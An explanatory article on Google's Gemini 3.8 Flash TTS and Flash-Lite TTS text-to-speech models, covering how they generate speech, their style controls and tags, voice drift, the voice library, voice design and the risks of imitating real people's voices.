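# Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS speech models

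## What Google released and how text-to-speech models work

Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. Google released them on 23 September 2026 as part of Gemini, its family of AI models. Google aims Flash TTS at creative work that needs close control over a performance. Flash-Lite TTS is cheaper and is meant for producing speech in bulk.

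Both models can read a script in a ready-made voice, as Google's earlier speech models could, but they also add two other ways to get a voice. A developer can describe a voice in words for the model to create, which Google calls voice design, or supply a recording of a real person for the model to copy, which Google calls voice replication. On launch day, Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that replication requires 30 seconds of audio and a consent check beforehand.

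In Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, Rechis and Cowen (2026) called the pair "our most expressive audio models yet". The comparison covers only Google's own models.

Developers got access through the Gemini API, which lets programs send requests to a model and receive its output, and through Google AI Studio, a website for trying the models. A day later, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that the models were reaching other users through two existing products, the research tool Gemini Notebook and Google Vids, which makes videos for work. 杨 added in *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that access through Google's enterprise API would follow. *Speech generation*, the product page from Google's AI research division, Google DeepMind, lists both models as being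 in "general availability", the software term for a finished product that customers can build on, rather than a preview that the maker may still change or withdraw.

### Reciting a text and holding a conversation

Google also offers a separate line of speech models called Live, which are easy to confuse with the TTS models because both produce speech. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026), published eight days before the TTS release, describes the 3.8 Live models as "live dialogue models". A Live model takes in a person's speech, generates a reply and speaks it. A TTS model accepts only text and outputs only audio, and it does not choose the words. Google's developer guide to the 3.8 models, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, recommends TTS for exact recitation with fine control over the sound, as in podcasts and audiobooks, and the Live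 models for open-ended conversation.

Google tries to improve different things in its Live and text-to-speech models. Li and Crew (2026) announced the newest Live model in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* on 2 December 2026, with speed as the main selling point. Gemini 4 Live starts to answer after 0.39 seconds, while its predecessor took more than a second, according to the text of that announcement in *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects product news. A caller would notice the faster response immediately, but an audiobook producer hardly would, and cares much more about whether the narrator sounds the same from chapter to chapter.

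Still, the two lines overlap. Gemini 4 Live has more than 2,000 preset voices and, for some developers, voice replication. A developer can also build a talking assistant around a TTS model by having a separate language model write each reply and sending the text to the TTS model. Engineers call this a cascade. Google recommends making one TTS request per turn in a cascade, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of script for one speaker. The extra step adds some delay, but it lets the developer check or change the text before it is spoken.

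### From text to sound

The design of many current speech models is based on that of the large language models that write text. A language model produces a sentence one small unit, or token, at a time, predicting each token from all those before it. A speech model can do the same with sound if the sound is also divided into tokens.

Raw audio is poorly suited to step-by-step prediction because it contains so many samples. The 3.8 models output 24,000 samples a second by default, each a 16-bit number recording the height of the sound wave at that instant, for a total of 384,000 bits per second. A model that predicted every sample in turn would need 24,000 steps to produce one second of speech. Engineers therefore first train a compressor, usually called a neural codec. The codec's encoder turns a recording into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, called audio tokens, and its decoder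 rebuilds the waveform from them. The engineers adjust the encoder and decoder together until the rebuilt recording sounds close to the original.

Once the codec exists, speech generation becomes a prediction problem. Write x for the script and any directions that go with it, v for the voice reference (a sample of the voice to use, or a numerical summary of one), and a₁, a₂, … a_T for the audio tokens of the finished recording. The model learns the probability of the whole sequence as a product of single steps:

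P(a₁, …, a_T | x, v) = P(a₁ | x, v) × P(a₂ | a₁, x, v) × … × P(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁, x, v)

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one and adds it to the input for the next step. The process stops when the model produces a marker for the end of the recording. The decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform.

A person can say "I never said that" in dozens of acceptable ways, and a model that averaged them would sound flat. Drawing from the probabilities gives one particular reading instead, so the same request sent twice can produce two somewhat different readings.

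Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a small early error can affect later ones. Over a long recording, these errors can add up until the speaker sounds like someone else. This is one cause of voice drift, an unwanted change in a generated voice over a long recording or between separate requests. Generating tokens in order also lets the decoder start on the first tokens while the model is still producing later ones. With the 3.8 models, a developer can request the audio in chunks as it is generated and play the beginning of a sentence before the model has finished the rest.

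The design described above is the common one. Google's terminology fits it, since the company sets limits in output tokens and mentions an audio reference. However, neither the developer guide nor the product page confirms that Flash TTS works this way in every detail.

### Who is speaking, and how

People listening to a recorded sentence can usually distinguish the voice's identity from its delivery. Identity is whose voice it is, which listeners recognise from its timbre, usual pitch, apparent age and accent. Delivery is how the person is speaking at that moment, such as quickly or slowly, loudly or in a whisper, or in a cheerful or tired tone. A friend's voice is still recognisable when its delivery changes.

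The 3.8 models take the voice and the style in separate parts of a request. In Google's simplest example, the text is "Have a wonderful day!", the voice is a ready-made one named Kore, and the style field, which describes the delivery of a whole turn, is "cheerful and friendly". A developer can replace Kore with Puck to get a different voice with the same delivery, or change the style to have Kore say the sentence in another mood.

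Text-to-speech models of the common design learn to copy a voice by training on many recordings in which the speaker stays the same. This teaches the model to continue in the voice of whatever audio it is given. If the reference is half a minute of speech from an unfamiliar speaker, the model generates the new sentence as a continuation of that person's speech. The reference doesn't need to contain any of the words in the script.

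According to its guide, Google trained the 3.8 models to rely first on the audio reference, so developers who want a stable voice should write less. An instruction such as "maintain identical timbre" increases drift in the voice. Google says the most common cause of drift is the long character descriptions that people wrote for earlier models. A plausible reason, which Google does not state, is that a long description gives the model a second, vaguer account of the speaker, which competes with the recording.

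Voice identity and delivery are not perfectly separate. Each ready-made voice has a label for its manner (Kore is "Firm", Puck is "Upbeat"), so choosing a voice also determines some of the delivery. Accent is harder to classify. Google's guide first lists it among the things that directions can steer, but Google later tells developers to keep permanent accent changes out of the style field and to pick a voice that already has the right accent. The two statements are probably consistent if an accent put on for a line counts as delivery and the accent a speaker grew up with counts as identity. A recording of a real person also combines identity and delivery, because it captures both the person's voice and their mood that day.

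### The earlier Gemini speech models

Google released two generations of Gemini TTS models before 3.8. The Gemini 2.5 models came out in 2025, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Text-to-Speech* recommended the Pro version for long-form content and professional narration. Pro could voice one or more speakers, with a choice of ready-made voices. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS followed on 15 April 2026 with 30 prebuilt voices, according to VoiceRadar's *Google ships Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 200 audio tags*. Audio tags are short markers in the script, such as one for whispering, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* presented them as a new degree of creative control.

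Neither earlier generation could design or replicate a voice. Users chose from Google's list of voices and could get a different character only by describing it in the prompt, though the model might not sustain it. Both models were previews. VoiceRadar noted that 3.1 Flash TTS could not stream audio as it generated it, which ruled it out for most live uses. The 3.8 release removed each of these limits, and Google now recommends Flash-Lite TTS, the cheaper of the two new models, as the replacement for 3.1 Flash TTS.

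### How many tokens make a second of speech

Google bills for audio tokens and caps the number that one request can produce, so the number of tokens per second determines both what a minute of speech costs and how long a recording can run. Two published limits indicate the rate for the older models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* sets the maximum output at 16,384 tokens, and the 2.5 Pro model has the same maximum. *gemini tts*, an unofficial copy of Google Cloud's documentation from November 2025, says the system cuts off recordings at about 655 seconds. At 25 tokens per second, 16,384 tokens would last 655.36 seconds, so 25 is almost certainly the rate of the 2.5 models. The copy is older than 3.1 Flash TTS, so the rate for that model is an inference from the identical token limit.

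At that rate, one token covers 40 milliseconds, or 960 samples of the waveform. A narrator who reads 150 words a minute uses about ten tokens a word. If every token were one choice from a list of 1,024 codes, it would carry ten bits, and a second of speech would come to 250 bits instead of the original 384,000, which is very little information to rebuild a voice from. Codec designers often solve this by using several codes for each slice of time, each correcting what the previous ones missed, or by leaving more of the fine detail to the decoder. Google may therefore be counting a bundle of codes as one token.

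It is unclear whether the 3.8 models also use 25 tokens per second of audio. Google DeepMind lists their limits as 8K input tokens and 64K output tokens but doesn't convert these into seconds. If the old rate still applies, one request can produce about 43 minutes of audio, four times as much as before. At 50 tokens per second, the limit would be about 22 minutes.

The input limit is weak evidence for the longer figure. A script of 8K tokens is roughly 6,000 English words, which take about 40 minutes to read aloud. The older models would have accepted such a script but cut off nearly three quarters of the audio. With 64K output tokens at the old rate, the output limit would nearly match the input limit, which would be a sensible design. Whether the designers intended this is a guess, so for anyone planning a long recording, timing a test request and checking its token count would be more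 reliable.

### What Google has disclosed about how it built the models

Google DeepMind publishes a model card for most of its models, a short document on how the company designed and evaluated the system. Its index, *Model cards*, lists a single card for the 3.8 audio family, updated on 24 September 2026. The card covers both TTS models and the two 3.8 Live models.

The cards in this series tend to refer readers to one another for details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the card for a sister family, describes its models as additions to the Gemini 3 series, built on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to that larger model's card for the architecture. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about training data than its earlier cards had contained. But Gemini 3 Pro is a general model that handles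 text and images as well as sound, so an account of its training data doesn't show which voices a speech model learned from. The sister card also doesn't establish that Google built the TTS models on Gemini 3 Pro.

In the developer guide and the product page, Google also does not state the size of the two models, how Flash-Lite TTS differs internally from Flash TTS, or how the codec works. Its only remark about training in either document is the one about anchoring on the audio reference. Neither document states how many hours of speech Google used, who the speakers were, or on what terms it obtained the recordings.

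## How a script is turned into directed speech

### One request from start to finish

To get speech from either model, a developer's program sends Google a short structured message that specifies the model, the script, the voice, and audio as the reply format. The program can also attach a note, which includes the style field, to each turn of the script. In the "Have a wonderful day!" example, the script contains only those four words, while "cheerful and friendly" goes in the note and Kore in the voice setting. A developer who has designed or replicated a voice enters its ID code in place of Kore. According to Google's guide, the models detect the language automatically, so the message doesn't have to specify it.

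The reply contains the recording as a long string of text characters, which the program decodes and saves as an audio file. Generation is faster than playback. *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (Willison, 2026) presents a web page for trying out the models. On launch day, Willison used it to voice a conversation between two pelicans with Flash TTS, and the 78-second clip took about 20 seconds to make. At that pace, a 40-minute recording would take about ten minutes.

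A program can request a stream to start playing speech before the whole recording is ready. A complete reply is by default a mono (one-channel) WAV file, which opens with a 44-byte header that holds the sample rate and other details a player needs. A stream delivers the same sound in pieces without headers, so the program can play them one after another. For phone systems, the models can also output mu-law (common in North America and Japan) and A-law (common in Europe and elsewhere), which both use 8 bits per sample. If the developer also lowers the rate to 8,000 samples a second, each second of speech takes 64,000 bits instead of 384,000.

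### Words in one field, directions in another

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS took the script and the directions in one block of text. As late as May 2026, Google's guide told developers to steer style, accent, pace and tone in natural language. Google's example prompt, which Willison republished when that model came out, was for a London radio presenter called Jaz. It opened with nearly 200 words of directions, including a character profile, a description of the studio at night, and director's notes on tone, pace and accent, followed by roughly 50 words for Jaz to say. Willison found the guide "surprising, to say the least". To change the accent, he edited the description so that Jaz came from Newcastle instead of Brixton.

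The words for Jaz contained more directions, such as "[excitedly]" and "[shouting]". Google Cloud's advice on prompting the same model included a formula that alternates tags in square brackets with spoken text. This format did not reliably separate the spoken words from the directions, so the model had to infer the difference from wording and layout, and a mistake could put a stage direction into the recording.

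The 3.8 models treat the text strictly as a transcript. Scenario, a company that offers Google's models on its own platform, reports in *Gemini TTS: The Essentials* (2026) that when its testers typed "(whispering nervously)" or "speak slowly and calmly" into the script, the models spoke those words as dialogue. In the same tests, the models neither spoke nor acted on square-bracket tags from the 3.1 era.

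The model may therefore read a direction in an old script aloud or ignore it. A producer will notice a narrator who says "whispering nervously" but may not notice when a line that should be whispered is spoken normally. Many owners of old scripts had little choice about converting them, since Scenario warned in October that Google might shut down 3.1 Flash TTS as early as 17 November 2026.

To convert the Jaz prompt, a developer would pick or design a voice with the right accent and character, put a phrase such as "high energy, upbeat" in the style field, and keep the 50 words of speech. They would leave out the studio skyline and the mixing desk. Some writers may miss these details, because a described scene can suggest a delivery that is hard to name in a short phrase. But keeping directions separate from the script makes the script safer to fill automatically. If an app reads emails aloud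 and one contains the sentence "speak slowly", the model should read those words out instead of slowing down.

The speech matched the script word for word in all 14 language varieties that Scenario tried, but that doesn't guarantee correct pronunciation. Transcription software transcribed "Brannock", the name of a character Scenario invented, as "Brennok". Scenario's remedy is to spell unusual names the way they sound.

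### What each control covers

The style field applies to a whole turn, so if a speaker's mood changes halfway through a speech, the developer has to split the speech into two turns and give each its own style. Google suggests using the field for emotion, pace, volume and pitch, with phrases such as "out of breath" or "monotone and flat". Because the field takes ordinary language, developers have to listen to the output to find out how the model performs a style such as "sarcastic".

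Many older speech systems accept SSML, a markup language in which a writer can set a pause in milliseconds or slow a sentence by a given percentage. Scenario found that the 3.8 models do not recognise it, so developers used to older software may miss that precision. A dubbing studio that has to fit a line into exactly three seconds of film, for example, must generate several takes or stretch the audio afterwards.

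An inline tag applies at one point in the script, where the writer inserts it in angle brackets, as in "Excuse me `<cough>` as I was saying". Google recommends about three dozen tags, nearly all for sounds that people make, such as a gasp, a yawn or a snort, plus a short and a long pause. VoiceRadar put the number of tags for the 3.1 model at more than 200. Much of the difference is because moods are now set in the style field, so there is no tag for "angry". Google also advises against tags for sound effects such as applause.

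The line between a sound and a style is not always clear. Google's guide gives whispering as an example for the style field and also lists a `<whispers>` tag, without stating how many words the tag affects. Other tags can also change how nearby words are spoken. When Scenario generated a wedding toast with tags for a sob and for crying, the neighbouring sentences sounded tearful too. A model that predicts each piece of sound from the sound before it would be expected to behave like this, because the earlier sound includes the sob.

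Scenario measured two long pauses in one clip at about 2.1 and 2.5 seconds, compared with roughly half a second between ordinary sentences. Its testers also found that tags sometimes fail. In one script, Flash TTS or Flash-Lite TTS spoke the words "short pause" on two takes in a row, although the same tag worked in other scripts. Replacing it with a long-pause tag fixed the problem. The unsupported tag `<sniff>` caused a bigger problem, because the model then read later tags aloud as well. A producer who generates speech in bulk could catch both faults by transcribing the audio with software and comparing the result with the script.

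Commas, dashes and ellipses in the script produce small hesitations, and a word in capitals gets more stress, as in Google's example "This is a VERY important point!" Google also recommends writing the way people talk, with an "uh" or a "hm" where a speaker would hesitate. If the model follows the transcript strictly, it will not add these itself, so a script in polished prose is likely to sound as if it is being read aloud.

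The last control adds a listener's reactions, such as "mm-hm" or "really?", which linguists call backchannels. In a two-speaker scene, the writer puts the reaction between two pipe characters inside the other person's turn, as in this example from Google: "So the launch is Thursday `|oh hmm|` Are we actually ready?" To make two people talk at once, the writer alternates their words and puts one person's in pipes, as in `|happy| happy |birthday| birthday`. Google says overlapping speech works best with Flash TTS.

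Scenario's sample scripts use pipes differently from how Google describes them. In one script, a podcast host hears that a war once started over a bucket, and his turn begins with `|no way|`. Under Google's description, the other host should say those words. Scenario mentions no problem with the clip, but it reports only that its software matched whole turns to the right character, so it's unclear who said "no way". Anyone who uses pipes this way would need to listen to the output to check.

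### A scene for two voices

Suppose a developer wants to voice a scene in which Mara and Tom are waiting alone for a night train and Mara hears a noise. The developer assigns a voice to each name, say Kore to Mara and Puck to Tom, and sends the scene as three turns. Each turn must include its speaker's name.

Mara begins with "Listen... `<short pause>` that is NOT the train", with "tense whisper" in the style field. The dots make her trail off, the tag adds a silence, and the capitals put the stress on "not". Tom answers, "`<laugh>` It's the vending machine `|oh|` and it does that all night", in the style "sleepy and amused". He laughs before his first word, and Mara says the "oh" in the middle of his line. Her relief needs a new turn because her first was styled as a whisper, so she says "You could have told me an hour ago" in a separate turn with the style "relieved, a little annoyed".

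| What the listener should hear | Where the developer puts it | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| A particular voice for each character | Voice settings for the whole request | Kore for Mara, Puck for Tom |
| The right character speaking | Speaker name on each turn | "Mara" |
| A mood, pace or volume that lasts | Style field of the turn | "tense whisper" |
| A sound or silence at one moment | Inline tag in the script | `<laugh>`, `<short pause>` |
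| Hesitation | Punctuation in the script | The dots after "Listen" |
| Stress on one word | Capitals in the script | "NOT" |
| A reaction from the listener | Between pipes in the other person's turn | Mara's "oh" |

Users of the earlier models had a lot of trouble with two-speaker scenes. In the developer-forum post *Gemini TTS Multi-Speaker Mode*, a company that makes podcast software reported 34 incidents in three weeks of using those models in production, including recordings that broke off early, speakers who swapped voices, and lines that were not in the script. The company built more than 20 workarounds.

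Scenario's results with the 3.8 models are much better. It ran its dialogues through software that sorts speech by speaker, and in every one the software found exactly two voices and matched each turn to the right character. The two reports are hard to compare, however, because Scenario tested a handful of short scenes and earns money from access to the models, while the podcast company described weeks of real use, in which rare faults are more likely to appear.

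One request can contain at most two speakers, and both must use prebuilt voices. If Mara had a designed voice or Tom a replicated one, the developer would have to generate each turn separately and join the recordings. The developer would also have to generate a scene with three or more characters in parts. Google advises requesting raw audio or removing the header from each file before joining them, since a header left in the middle would play as a brief burst of noise.

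Generating the speakers separately also affects the performance. The model would produce Tom's answer without Mara's whisper as context, so his reaction to her tone would depend entirely on his style field. Mara's "oh" would need its own recording, and an editor would have to lay it over Tom's sentence. A single request for both speakers avoids this work but returns them in one mono track, so the editor can't turn up Tom alone where they overlap.

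### Keeping the voice steady

Users of the earlier models reported voice drift both between recordings and within them. In the forum post *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a developer wrote that the same voice with the same settings could sound like a different speaker, with a changed timbre, pitch and apparent age, and that the next request might return something close to the original. The developer used the model through an intermediary service, so Google's model may not have been the only cause. In another thread, *Metallic sounds using gemini-2.5-flash-preview-tts*, users complained of a metallic sound that often began a few minutes into a long clip.

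Engineers can measure this kind of change with software that turns a recording into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Two recordings of the same person produce similar lists, so the further apart the lists are, the more the voice has drifted. ExtendsClass, a small website for developers, described a test of this type that covered 30 preset voices, three versions of Gemini TTS and six languages, with ten recordings for each of the 540 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that paying for the more capable model did not produce a steadier voice.

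Google trained the 3.8 models to anchor on the voice reference first, so it recommends leaving the style field empty on the first try and says most requests need no style instructions. If one turn needs a different delivery, the developer adds a few words, such as "muttering, then reassuring". To keep the same baseline over several turns, the developer repeats exactly the same short phrase in each one.

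Developers leave age, gender and names out of the style field because these describe the speaker rather than the delivery. The long character profiles that worked for 3.1 Flash TTS now go into voice design, where the developer uses them once to create a voice and then sends only its ID. For a talking assistant, the developer leaves the style empty or uses the same phrase throughout the conversation. If long replies still sound wrong, Google recommends splitting them into shorter turns rather than writing stronger directions.

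Google says that instructions to hold the voice steady make drift worse, but it publishes no figures to support this. A developer could easily test the claim by generating the same passage ten times with such an instruction and ten times without it, then comparing the speaker embeddings.

Scenario's tests give some support to the advice on empty style fields. Its platform has no style field, so the testers worked only with the script, the tags and the choice of voice. They still produced a villain's monologue and a wedding toast that moves from laughter to tears. But the clips were short, and the testers did not compare them with versions that used a style, so the tests do not show how well the style field works or whether short phrases in it are harmless over a long recording.

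Some variation is desirable. An audiobook narrator should sound different in a chase scene than in a description of a garden, and the developer who complained about 3.1 Flash TTS said that expressive variation was welcome. According to Google's guide, the goal is to let the model vary naturally around the stable point provided by the voice reference.

### How long a recording can run

Keverenge reported that both models can keep voices consistent across hours of audio, and Constantin also mentioned audio lasting hours. A single request can't produce a recording that long at a normal speaking pace, because its output is limited to 64K tokens. At 25 tokens a second, the likely rate of the older models, that is about 43 minutes of audio (64,000 ÷ 25 = 2,560 seconds). Two hours would need 180,000 tokens.

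A single request could not produce two hours of audio at any token rate, so the claim fails for single requests even though the rate for the 3.8 models is uncertain. The audio would fit only if the models used about nine tokens a second or fewer, and even then the script would be too long. At 150 words a minute, two hours of narration take 18,000 words, but the input limit of 8K tokens holds roughly 6,000. 3.1 Flash TTS had the same input limit, so the new models accept no more text per request than it did.

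The claim about hours must therefore refer to many recordings in the same voice, joined end to end. A ten-hour audiobook has about 90,000 words and would take at least 15 requests, or about a hundred on Scenario's platform, which accepts 5,000 characters at a time. Joining helps stability because every request starts again from the same voice reference, so errors that build up in one chapter do not carry over into the next. But each request also samples anew from the model's probabilities, so the pace, loudness or energy can jump at a join. Listeners will notice this less at a chapter break than in the middle of a paragraph.

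Google's guide recommends Flash TTS over Flash-Lite TTS for long narration, citing its stable voice and room tone (the faint background sound of a recording). Press reports make the stability claim for both models. The guide includes no measurements of either model over several hours, and Scenario's longest scripts run about a minute. An audiobook publisher would need to generate several chapters and compare the last with the first before relying on the claim.

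## Choosing a ready-made voice or designing one from a description

Google offers two sets of ready-made voices with the 3.8 models: 30 studio voices and a much larger collection called the Extended Voice Library. A developer who finds nothing suitable in either can use voice design instead.

### The ready-made voices

Each studio voice has a name, usually that of a moon or a star, and a short label, such as "Gravelly" for Algenib, "Breathy" for Enceladus and "Gentle" for Vindemiatrix. Some voices share a label (Kore, Orus and Alnilam are all "Firm"), and few labels indicate the speaker's age, gender or accent, so a developer has to listen to the voices to choose between them.

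The library's entries are more detailed, giving each voice's language, accent, gender and pitch, a persona such as "Narrator", and a short description. It also covers regional varieties, and Constantin mentions Mexican Spanish, Quebec French and Scots English. Developers can listen to the voices in Google AI Studio or search the list programmatically.

Suppose a publisher wants a low-pitched female voice with a British or American accent to narrate an audiobook. The publisher's program sets the accent filter to "British" and "American", gender to "female", pitch to "low" and context to "Audiobook". A voice must match all four filters, but either accent satisfies the accent filter.

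The language filter requires an exact match, so "en" will not find a voice labeled "en-GB". The free-text search matches text anywhere in a voice's name or description, even inside a longer word, so a search for "male" also finds every description that contains "female".

Google Cloud's *Generate speech with Gemini TTS*, the guide for enterprise API customers, lists only two voice filters: free text and the source of the voice (ready-made, designed or replicated). A program using this API would have to fetch the entries and do its own sorting by accent or pitch.

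### How many voices the library contains

Google has published different figures for the size of the library. Constantin's launch-day report and Google Cloud's guide both give the total as more than 2,000 voices. The developer guide lists "hundreds" beyond the 30 studio voices, while Google DeepMind's product page gives "over a thousand" in one place and "thousands" in another. The web tool that Willison built on launch day loaded 2,089 voices.

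Willison's number is the most useful because it is a count of the entries that Google's service returned. The service lists studio and library voices together, so the library probably had 2,059 voices that day. The list would also include any custom voices in Willison's account, but he is unlikely to have made many within hours of the release. The lower figures are imprecise but not false, and "hundreds" may date from when the library was smaller.

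The service returns 50 voices at a time by default, so a program that requests only the first page would show its user about 2% of the collection.

### Designing a voice step by step

The developer first writes a description in Google AI Studio or in a request from a program. Google DeepMind lists accent, age, pitch and texture as traits to specify. The description can also include a role. Constantin reports that Google's examples include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon.

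Google's service creates the voice and sends back an ID that begins with "voice_", along with a short sample recording. If the developer likes the sample, they use the ID in later requests instead of the description. Otherwise, they can revise the description and create another voice.

According to Google Cloud's guide, the ID refers to a stored copy of the description and the audio that the model generated from it. The model then uses that audio as its reference for the voice. Once created, a designed voice therefore works much like a replicated one, except that its reference audio doesn't come from a real person.

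The two stages can be written in the notation used earlier, where x is the script, v the voice reference and a₁, …, a_T the audio tokens. Let d be the description. The model first draws a reference from

P(v | d)

and Google saves it. For each later request, the model draws the speech from

P(a₁, …, a_T | x, v)

The description d does not appear in the second formula. The formulas are simplified, since Google hasn't published the exact calculation, but they help explain why a saved voice is steadier than a repeated description. Saving v keeps the same voice across requests, whereas a model given only the description could produce a different voice each time, because thousands of people would fit "a Scottish woman in her sixties".

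For the same reason, developers can't rely on the description to recreate a voice. If the model samples when it creates a voice, as speech models usually do, sending the same description again will probably produce a different one. Developers who want to keep using a voice therefore need to save its ID.

### An example description

Suppose a maritime museum wants a retired ferry captain to narrate its audio guide. The museum could design the voice with this description:

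"The speaker is a retired ferry captain, a woman in her late sixties from Glasgow with a local accent. Her voice is low and slightly husky, and she speaks clearly and without hurry."

These traits should stay the same for the whole tour. Her mood will change from room to room, so the museum sets it in the style field instead of the description.

| What the museum wants | Where it goes | Wording |
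|---|---|---|
| Age | Voice design | "in her late sixties" |
| Accent | Voice design | "from Glasgow with a local accent" |
| Timbre and usual pitch | Voice design | "low and slightly husky" |
| Usual pace | Voice design | "without hurry" |
| A secretive tone in the smugglers' room | Style field | "hushed, conspiratorial" |
| A faster account of a storm | Style field | "urgent, speaking rapidly" |
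| A laugh at one point | Inline tag in the script | `<chuckle>` |

Pace appears in both places because the captain has a usual speed and sometimes departs from it.

Including a temporary mood in the voice description could cause problems later. If the museum asked for a captain who is "delighted to see you", the model would probably generate delighted reference audio, and every later request would start from that recording, including the one about a shipwreck. With a neutral description, the style field can more easily make the voice cheerful or somber.

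The museum should also consider its most difficult room when choosing a sample. A voice that sounds excellent in a greeting may be tiring over a long tour, so it would make sense to try it on a few real passages before recording everything.

### How long Google keeps a designed voice

A project, meaning an account unit in Google's developer services, can hold 200 custom voices, including both designed and replicated ones. Constantin reported that users can save voices for reuse across projects, which is true of creative projects such as books or games. But Google Cloud isolates a voice's stored data to the account project that created it, so the voice's ID probably won't work in a company's other account projects.

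A large game with, say, 300 speaking characters could reach the limit. The studio could design voices for the main cast and use library voices, which don't count toward the limit, for the minor characters. Each successful design request stores a voice, so rejected attempts can also use up space, though the developer can delete them at any time. Google Cloud also limits how many voices a project may create per minute.

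Google deletes a custom voice after a year without use. Each speech request with the voice restarts the year. A shop that uses its designed voice only for Christmas advertising could lose it if it records a few days later than it did the year before. Generating one short sentence in the summer would prevent this.

Deleting a voice also deletes its description and reference audio. Google says it keeps this material, encrypted, only to rebuild voices when it updates the underlying model. If the material is missing, the voice stops working after an update and the developer has to recreate it.

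Google does not promise that a rebuilt voice will sound identical to the old one. After an update, the publisher of an audiobook series could check for differences by regenerating a paragraph from an earlier volume and comparing the two recordings.

Ready-made voices, including those in the library, also work in places where designed ones don't, such as two-speaker requests. The successor to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech as people talk, accepts voices from the library but not custom ones, according to Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A company that wants the same voice in its recorded videos and live translation would have to choose one from the library.

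### How a model learns what a description sounds like

Google does not explain in its two guides or on its product page how it trained the models to turn descriptions into voices. In one published method, researchers collect many recordings, attach a description of the voice to each, and train a model to predict the audio tokens from the description and the transcript. After enough examples, the model associates "husky" with the sounds that husky recordings have in common, and it can follow descriptions that combine words that never appeared together in training.

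The hard part is getting the voice descriptions. Audiobooks come with matching text, but hardly anyone writes down what the narrator sounds like. Paying people to do this is slow, so early collections were small.

Lyth and King (2024), in *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations*, used software to describe the recordings instead. Their programs measured properties such as the speaker's pitch and how much it varied, the speaking rate, and the noise and echo in the room. A classifier estimated the accent. The researchers converted the measurements into words, such as "slowly" for a low speaking rate, and a language model turned the words into ordinary sentences. They labelled 45,000 hours of speech this way and used it to train a speech model that took directions in the same kind of language.

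This method works best for qualities that software can measure easily, such as pitch, and a quality like "guttural" is much harder to reduce to a number. Diwan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets*, combined human and automatic labels to cover 59 qualities. People labelled 342 hours of speech, and software extended the labels to another 2,427 hours. For lasting qualities of a voice, the software copied labels from speakers whom people had already labelled to others who sounded similar.

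Diwan and colleagues also separated qualities of the speaker, such as a nasal voice, from qualities of a particular utterance, such as a whisper. Google separates voice design from the style field in nearly the same way. In listening tests, a model trained on the new data scored 7.9% higher than the best earlier system for matching the requested style.

Google may have done something similar on a larger scale. Its general Gemini models can take in audio and write text, so they could describe recordings cheaply. But this is a guess, and Google could also have used human labels or descriptions written by the voice actors it hired.

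### Where descriptions fail

A vague description such as "a friendly nurse" does not specify gender, age or accent, so the model has to supply all three. It fills them in with whatever its training data makes likely, which can reproduce a stereotype.

In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) gave models instructions such as "Act like a nurse" and found gender bias for certain occupations. The strength of the bias varied between models of different sizes. They did not test the 3.8 models. A developer who designs one nurse's voice can easily specify a man. The bias matters more in an app that designs hundreds of voices from job titles, because there may be nobody who listens to them all together and notices the pattern.

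Longer descriptions help avoid vagueness. *What kind of voices can I create using Voice Design?*, a help page from the competing speech company ElevenLabs, suggests "middle-aged female newsreader" as a simple start but says more detail typically gives more accurate results. Google's warning about long character descriptions applies only to the style field, because voice design has no reference voice yet for the description to conflict with.

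Contradictory descriptions are harder to fix. If someone asks for a six-year-old with a deep bass voice, hardly any real recordings will match, and the model may follow only half of the request. ElevenLabs has a setting that controls how closely a voice follows its description, but neither of Google's guides mentions an equivalent. Google also doesn't say which trait takes priority, so developers can only find out by listening to the sample recording. Fictional characters such as dragons are less of a problem, because a model can learn from recordings of actors playing monsters.

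Accents are also difficult, because learning one takes recordings of many speakers from the region and labels precise enough to distinguish it from other accents. If the training data labels speakers from Glasgow, Aberdeen and the Hebrides simply as "Scottish", the model is unlikely to learn to treat "Glasgow" as anything more specific. In a voice-design test by the speech company Hume AI, Flash TTS led on accents, but it and both of its competitors scored lower on accents than they did overall.

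A developer from outside a region may not notice that its accent is wrong. The museum in Glasgow would notice immediately if its captain sounded like an American actor playing a Scot, but a games studio in Tokyo might not. If the library has a ready-made voice for the region, it is probably the safer choice, though a native speaker should still listen to it.

### Descriptions that aim at a real person

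Someone could also use voice design to imitate a particular person, either by giving a name or by describing a famous voice. Google does not require the consent recording that protects people from unauthorised replication, because it generates a designed voice from text rather than from anyone's recording.

For most people, the risk of being imitated from a written description is small, because a description fits too many speakers to reproduce a private individual's voice closely enough to fool their family. A celebrity with an unusual voice is an easier target, because many people can describe the voice and a loose resemblance may be enough for an advertisement. A user can also generate several voices and keep the closest.

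OpenAI faced a related dispute in May 2024 over Sky, a voice in ChatGPT. The actor Scarlett Johansson said it sounded strikingly like her, and OpenAI withdrew it but said it had recorded a different actor. The resemblance was enough to cause the dispute, even without any copying of Johansson's recordings.

Neither of Google's two guides mentions a filter for descriptions that name or evoke a real person. However, the December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using the results to impersonate someone, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and with the intention to deceive. That wording could allow a labelled parody but would rule out a fake endorsement.

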